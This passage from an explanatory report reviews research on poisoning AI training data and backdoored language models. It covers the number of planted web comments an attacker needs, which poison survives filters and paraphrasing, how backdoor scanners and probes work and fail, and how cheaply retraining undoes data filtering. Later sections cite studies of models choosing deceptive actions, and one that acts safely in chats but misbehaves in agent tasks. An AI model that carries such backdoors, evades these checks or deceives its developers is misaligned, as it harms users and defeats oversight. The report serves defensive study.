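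Commercial post-training is also likely to be longer and more varied than that of the poisoned agents, whose reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks. Their training left out the short stage between pretraining and post-training that Olmo 3 went through. Hu and colleagues say the effect of that stage on the poison is unknown.

All three teams put the poison directly into the corpus, so their doses don't count the documents that a developer's selection and filters would remove. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13% of poisoned comments planted on web pages would reach the final corpus. At that rate, an attacker would need to plant about 190,000 comments to get 250 into the corpus, and about 385 million to deliver the full agent dose of about 500,000 short documents.

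The planted behaviours were also simple. The agents learned to write one fixed command, though an attacker could vary its effect by changing the program it downloads. Hu and colleagues did not test commands that adapt to the user's computer, or a coding agent that adds a different hidden flaw to each program it edits. Such flaws would be harder to recognise than a fixed command, but the behaviour may also be harder to plant.

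## What protects training data from tampering?

Developers can reliably detect a file that has changed since someone approved it, but they have no equally reliable way to recognise a page that an attacker poisoned from the start, because it may look like any other page. Filters catch the crudest poisoned data and scans of trained models find some backdoors, but researchers have rarely tested these methods against an attacker who knows how they work.

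### Fingerprints and signatures

A hash, or digital fingerprint, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one pixel of a picture produces a completely different hash. If the makers of an image dataset publish each picture's hash, the download program can discard any picture that doesn't match, such as one that an attacker swapped in after buying a lapsed domain.

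The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with five other agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends hashing all the raw data in such a dataset. It also recommends that the dataset's makers periodically download their own files again and investigate any changes.

A hash check misses a picture that an attacker had already altered when the dataset's makers hashed it. It also rejects pictures that have changed harmlessly, for example because a site resized them, so users who run the check lose some good data. Anyone who can edit the list of hashes can make a poisoned file pass.

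A digital signature lets a downloader check that nobody has changed the list since its makers signed it. The NSA wants everyone who revises a dataset to sign the revision. It also recommends a signed log of changes that allows only new entries, and says a developer should stop a training run if its database fails the check.

Signed provenance records show who handled a document and when, which helps a developer trace poisoned data once someone finds it. They don't show whether the document is true or safe. If a forum user posts a false claim before the document is first signed, every signature will still be valid.

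### Snapshots and sources

For sites like Wikipedia, the NSA endorses two defences that researchers had already proposed: copying articles in random order, and delaying snapshots so that volunteers can review recent edits. The English Wikipedia snapshot takes nearly a day, so if the order is random, a false edit may have to stay up for many hours to be included. The review period stops only the edits that volunteers recognise as false.

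Ordinary web pages have no such volunteers and no approved original to compare with. NSA suggests relying on agreement between sites, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many of them. That would stop an attacker who controls one site, but the Pravda network has more than 190. It would also exclude the hobbyist's guide to gear hubs, which appears on only one site. The guidance gives no test results for this idea. It advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data to avoid it for now, which would rule out most of the corpus for a general language model.

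A developer can also limit how many documents it takes from each site. If an attack needs 250 documents, a limit of 100 per site forces the attacker to use at least three sites. The limit does little to stop an attacker who can post on other people's pages.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that 3.4% of the pages in a Common Crawl sample had comments, and that about 23% of those let visitors post without an account. A crawl of two billion pages would include about 15 million such pages.

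The researchers then replaced real comments in crawled pages with poisoned ones and ran the pages through Olmo 3's cleaning steps. About 4% of the poisoned comments survived, so an attacker would have to post about 6,300 to get 250 into the corpus. That number rises to 190,000 if the attacker tries random web pages, most of which have no comments. Pages with their original comments survived filtering only slightly more often than poisoned pages (7.2% compared with 5.5%), so the filters rejected most of the pages for reasons other than the poison.

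The team suggests removing comments before training or filtering them separately. A developer could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Site owners could require accounts and limit how fast people post. The team did not test these proposals.

### Why ordinary prose gets through

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a poisoned document, so an attacker has to vary the wording, which is easy with a language model. In the comment experiment, removing duplicate documents did not change how much poison survived.

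Quality filters work well against text that looks strange. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted sequences designed to show later whether a model had trained on a dataset. An ordinary quality classifier marked every sequence as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them.

A perplexity filter discards text to which a reference model assigns low probability, which catches most gibberish. A program can easily find chat-formatted poison by searching for labels such as "User" and "Assistant". But a fluent sentence claiming that one make of car is safer than another has the same form as millions of legitimate sentences. To reject it, a developer would have to check the claim or discover who planted it.

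Rewriting the text with another model has the same weakness. *Computational Propaganda* reports a further test in which a model paraphrased about 250 to 300 poisoned documents of each kind.

| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| The trigger for a harmful answer | 6.7% |
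| A claim that one company or product is better | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore offers some protection against backdoors that depend on an exact string. But a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, including any false claims. The harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, even though their triggers mostly disappeared.

Quality filters also tend to score whole pages, so one comment may barely change the score. In one example, a page scored almost 300 times the cut-off even though a comment on it claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The researchers let GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback. The revised comments were not significantly more likely to survive filtering, perhaps because the rest of the page mattered more than the comment.

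### Filters against subtle poison

The hardest test of filters so far concerns post-training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models on short, everyday answers from another model instructed to favour a person, country or religion. The answers never mentioned the favoured subject, but the trained models picked up the preference. Unlike subliminal learning, the transfer also worked between different families of models.

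The team first checked that its filters could catch a crude backdoor, in which the poisoned examples contained an odd marker word.

| Filter | Crude poison caught | Subtle poison caught | Clean examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual word counts | 100% | 4.1% to 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% |

The word filter flagged subtle poison only slightly more often than clean data, and the judge flagged it less often. When the team told the judge exactly how the attack worked and which subject it favoured, it still caught no more than 5.8% of the poison. After a random tenth of the pro-Reagan data was removed, GPT-4.1 trained on the rest named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers. The rate was 64% when the informed judge filtered the data, and 60% when another model paraphrased every answer in the training data.

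This attack requires far more poisoned data than an outsider could easily plant. In the main tests, every example was poisoned. The effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, and poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. A dishonest supplier of a whole dataset could poison that much, but someone posting comments probably couldn't.

Filters also work poorly when the poison is a small part of the data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text on 100 poisoned and 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. It set them to flag 2% of the examples, the true share of poison, which a real developer would not know. Most versions of the detectors caught none of the poison. The best scored 0.378 on F1, a measure that combines the share of poison caught with the share of flags that are correct. Since it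 flagged about as many examples as were poisoned, it must have caught a little over a third of the poisoned ones.

Defenses work better against some attacks on image models. *TraceGuard* (2026) looks for groups of captioned pictures that share suspicious patterns, and reports suppressing a range of attacks in 19 test configurations. It lists attackers who adapt and false alarms on entirely clean data as important limits.

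### The base-rate problem

Even an excellent filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, and a filter catches all of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the clean ones. It flags about a million clean documents, so only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. In general:

poisoned share of flagged documents = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

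Here d is the share of poisoned documents that the filter catches, f is the share of clean documents that it flags, and p is the share of all documents that are poisoned.

A developer can discard a million documents out of a billion with little loss, since ordinary cleaning removes far more. Finding out whether anyone attacked the corpus is harder. Checking a million documents at one minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

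Draganov and colleagues measured false alarm rates of 3.6% to 7.8%, much higher than 0.1%. At those rates, a filter would discard 36 million to 78 million of every billion clean documents. Much of the discarded text might be unusual but useful writing, and large models can learn even from text that developers normally throw out.

A filter that misses some poisoned documents still forces an attacker to plant more of them. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents in the corpus and the filter catches a fraction d, the attacker must plant about 250/(1 − d). A filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, while one that catches 5% raises it only to about 263.

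### Scanning a finished model

A developer can also look for a backdoor after training, however the poisoned data got in. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) relies on the model's memorisation of its training data. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally surround chat messages, which can make a backdoored model reproduce parts of its poisoned examples, including the trigger.

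The scanner then tests strings from this output as possible triggers. When a prompt contains a real trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text, and the model's next words become unusually predictable. The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With a sample that small, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. The scanner also found working triggers for most of six models that wrote insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the paper concludes that the scanner cannot certify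 a large frontier model.

The scanner has trouble when the trigger is a subject or a tone rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short outputs from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and using that output as a prompt would not have activated the backdoor. This tested only whether the model leaks its trigger, not the whole scanner.

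Other methods check the model's parameters for signs of a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with clean ones and detected every backdoor in its tests, but it flagged two of six clean models when their training settings differed from those of the comparison models. After a correction, it flagged neither and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. Attempts to disguise the backdoor did not affect detection, but none of them changed the layers where the detector found its strongest signal. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) explicitly assumes that the attacker does not adapt to its detector.

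Outside auditors often have no access to a model's parameters. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a way to look for backdoors without them, by repeatedly feeding a model's answers back to it in the hope that it would produce its own trigger. This worked in 2.16% of rounds, and clean models produced two false triggers in 1,185 rounds.

Draganov and colleagues tried questioning their models directly. A judge thought something was wrong in 100% of tests on models with an ordinary planted preference, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. The method did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

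### Watching a model in use

Some detectors check each request as it arrives. One type is a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, even though they were built from examples with neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The probes ranked a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

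In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a probe perfectly separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones, even when the attacker tried two ways of hiding the signal. The researchers built the probe from labelled examples of triggered prompts, which a real defender would not have. They also studied an unusual kind of model that reasons in internal numbers rather than words.

*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors using a common way of speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. A triggered backdoor makes the large model reject more of the draft. Most of the false alarms came from short answers. If both models have learned the same backdoor, they agree on the malicious answer and the detector may miss it, so a developer that trains both on the same poisoned corpus can't rely on this check.

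False alarms matter more when a detector checks every request. The detector in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), built for models that write by filling in hidden words, wrongly flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of inputs to clean models. At those rates, a service with a million requests a day would get more than 50,000 false alarms daily.

### Clean training and limits on agents

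A developer who suspects a backdoor can train the model further on clean data, but this does not reliably remove the backdoor. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, the attack still worked at least 99% of the time after 25 passes over 9,000 clean examples at normal settings. Only much stronger training settings removed it completely. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) says the main remedy for a model flagged by Microsoft's scanner is to discard it.

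Clean training worked better in the comment experiment. Before post-training, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) favoured the planted company or product 18 to 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. Training on clean worked examples reduced this to 2.6 points for chat-formatted poison and to zero for plain prose. Hu and colleagues found the opposite in their command-line agents, where descriptive prose lasted better than sample conversations. A developer therefore can't predict from the format alone which poison will fade.

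Limits on what an agent may do can help even when nobody knows about the backdoor or its trigger. An agent restricted to approved servers could not have downloaded the attacker's program in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A person could also approve each command, but might not notice anything odd about a setup script that looks routine. The experiment did not test these limits, and they would not help against a biased recommendation or a hidden flaw in code that the user asked for.

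### Official advice and developers' practice

The NSA's advice on hashes and random snapshots addresses attacks that researchers have demonstrated in detail. Other parts of its advice rest more on judgement. The agency suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, but in later experiments more clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned documents an attack needed. It also recommends removing statistically unusual examples, which does little against poisoned examples that look ordinary. It says sudden changes in a system's accuracy or behaviour may indicate an attack, but a backdoor causes no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

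The NSA wants suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. This gives customers some legal and commercial protection, but a supplier can't certify that data is free of poison nobody has found. In its guidance, the agency acknowledges that filtering web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe a method.

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy that classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. It gives developers a shared vocabulary and describes possible defences, but following it is voluntary. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding law for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the article applies, these systems must include measures against data poisoning where appropriate, though it does not specify a detection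 rate.

Leading developers have described their general safety work more fully than their defences against poisoned data. The common practices GAO listed in 2024 included benchmark tests, reviews by staff from several disciplines, and red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. All of these examine the model's behaviour, so they could easily miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The developers acknowledged in their documents that their models may be vulnerable to poisoning.

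Microsoft recommends combining its scanner with secure development systems, red teaming and monitoring. The company also scans prominent models in its catalogue for malware, meaning malicious code in the model's files rather than a backdoor the model has learned.

Anthropic uses probes to look for hostile instructions in the web pages, emails and files that its models read while working, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026). The probes protect a model in use rather than its training data. In the paper's tests on six open models, probes built in the standard way flagged most harmless text that resembled an attack.

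## Does leaving dangerous material out of the data make a model safer?

Developers can also filter out accurate, well-written text that could help someone build a weapon. Models trained without it contain less information about the subject, and they are harder to retrain for misuse than models that have only been trained to refuse. But filtered models can still use the missing information when a user supplies it, and an attacker who has suitable text can train them on it for little money.

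### Refusing and not knowing

A model that refuses a dangerous question often still contains the answer, and some users find prompts that make it respond anyway. The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a user can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps of such training, where a step is one update of the parameters.

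A model that was never trained on dangerous information can't output it when its refusals fail. An attacker has to find the missing text and train the model on it. General quality filters don't give this protection, because they keep clear papers on dangerous subjects as good training data.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on the full corpus and others on a version without text on certain areas of biology. They measured the effect with harmless public test questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

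The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which has about 6,000 entries according to EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the corpus. A small classifier can then screen the rest. Both stages together took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

For the main pretraining run, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final stage, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of the documents for one model, while filtering with the classifier removed 5.0% for another. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so it also removed some harmless biology documents.

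Many of the test questions were easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a harder version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

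The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on relevant text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its processing of dangerous text. It stopped working even after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models. Companies often fine-tune models on their own documents, so they could disable a safeguard like this by accident.

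Filtering did not stop models from answering well when the prompt included a scientific abstract that contained the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up the information removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using supplied text, which is a reason to combine it with filtering. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

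The team also tried teaching the models false information about the subject. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and sometimes raised the models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge test.

### Anthropic's test and token filtering

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of ordinary abilities. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because the model's lead over random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They did not test retraining.

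The researchers' most accurate classifier scored best on test documents written by a model, but when they used it as a second check on real pretraining data, the trained model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly. Developers therefore can't judge a filter only by how well it sorts artificial examples.

Dropping a whole document wastes harmless text if only a few sentences are dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the model can read a filtered token but does not learn to predict it. In the other, a blank marker replaces the token. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

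The largest models with blanked-out tokens scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse at biology, but no worse at other subjects. Their loss on medical text matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. At 20 tokens per parameter, those unfiltered models would have roughly 20 million and 330 million parameters. The first is smaller than any model trained in the study, so the 7,000 figure seems to be an extrapolation.

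Filtering also held up better against retraining than one method of unlearning. When the filter had blanked out individual tokens, restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as many training tokens as it did after unlearning. When the filter had removed whole documents, it took only 1.5 times as many.

### What it costs to undo

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated the cost of retraining. They studied models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences rather than text, and left proteins from viruses out of the training data. The filter worked better on larger models. In one prediction task, as the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on virus proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

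Fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost at most about $80 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in the Deep Ignorance models would also cost less than $100, if the attacker already has suitable text.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training, and they expect an attacker's main obstacle to be data. The test questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur who has only a rented computer, but a group with its own experts could probably get past it.

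Other researchers doubt that missing knowledge fully explains the resistance. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the Deep Ignorance models' advantage can disappear or even reverse after a change that takes little compute and leaves the models' answers the same. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that, even without retraining, the internal activity of one filtered biological model could be used to make some predictions nearly as well as that of an unfiltered model.

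### Inference, dual use and access

A capable model might work out what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents, and they warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. So far, filtering has become more effective as models grow, but the largest models in these experiments are much smaller than commercial ones. They add that a model would reveal more of what it is doing if it had to reason its way to the missing knowledge, which would make misuse easier to detect.

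Filtering also removes science that doctors and researchers need. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers could offer the filtered version to the public and an unfiltered one to approved users. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so the developer could add the material back later without retraining from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database that the filtered model can read, since they found that the model can still use the removed information when it is supplied as text.

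Developers can instead train on the dangerous text but confine what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters, which they delete before release. *DETER* (2026) says that one such method withstands hostile retraining and can work better than filtering when some of the data is mislabeled.

Filtering is most useful for open-weight models, because their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw copies. A company that runs its own model can check each request and block accounts, but it may still want to filter because those checks sometimes fail.

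### When toxic text helps

The case for filtering is weaker when the aim is to change how a model behaves rather than what it knows. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which, while the model generates text, shifts its internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

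| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on toxic text made the model more toxic before steering but easier to correct, probably because it learned a clearer internal representation of toxicity that steering could target without disturbing much else. With weak steering, this model scored lower for toxicity than the model trained on clean data did with strong steering, and it lost less of its general language ability. Beyond about 10% toxic text, the benefit of steering shrank. These were small models trained on at most 26 billion tokens, so the best share of toxic text for a commercial model could be quite different.

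O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile this with their own results. A filter can remove a scientific fact because it comes from a small number of documents, but a model can produce rudeness from ordinary words, without special knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also reports that filtering seems to last when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets toxicity. However, filtering a niche scientific topic doesn't seem to last either, so the difference between facts and behaviour does not fully explain when filtering lasts.

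Even when filtering removes knowledge, it can make refusals harder to teach. After Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones.

### Stories about misbehaving AI

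Training data also contains novels, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that a model told to act as an AI assistant will imitate those systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus model-written documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the data. These documents showed the systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

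Each of the test's 4,174 questions offered a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving the developers. The model-written documents covered situations from the questions based on articles, but not from those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions |
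|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. The article results partly reflect direct practice, since each question had about 2,800 matching documents, but the textbook results show that the effect went beyond those situations. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Random guessing between two options would choose the harmful action half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% may reflect little more than guessing. The extra bad examples also made no difference on the textbook questions.

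Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not eliminate them. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model with extra bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that the bad examples made the behaviour easier to correct, as Li and colleagues found with toxic text.

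Adding the good examples lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests of general ability. Adding them only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try this without restarting training. However, the good examples did not stop fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples from making a model misbehave more widely. Post-training was also simpler than at leading companies, with no reinforcement learning.

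A model's choice between two written options is also a poor guide to what it will do as an agent. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which standard safety training made a misbehaving model act safely in chats but not in agent tasks. Further training on documents that distinguished cheating on tasks from bad behaviour in general removed the problem.

### Which developers filter?

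Developers' documents show that some filtering is common, but rarely specify whether it covers hazardous science. Rathi and Radford say that most leading developers use basic filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues also cite Anthropic, but found that no developer gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results. Anthropic's 2025 post describes an experiment and does not state that the company filters the data for its released Claude models this way.

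According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus and plan to add filters for individual harms later.

Developers of biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues report that the makers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.
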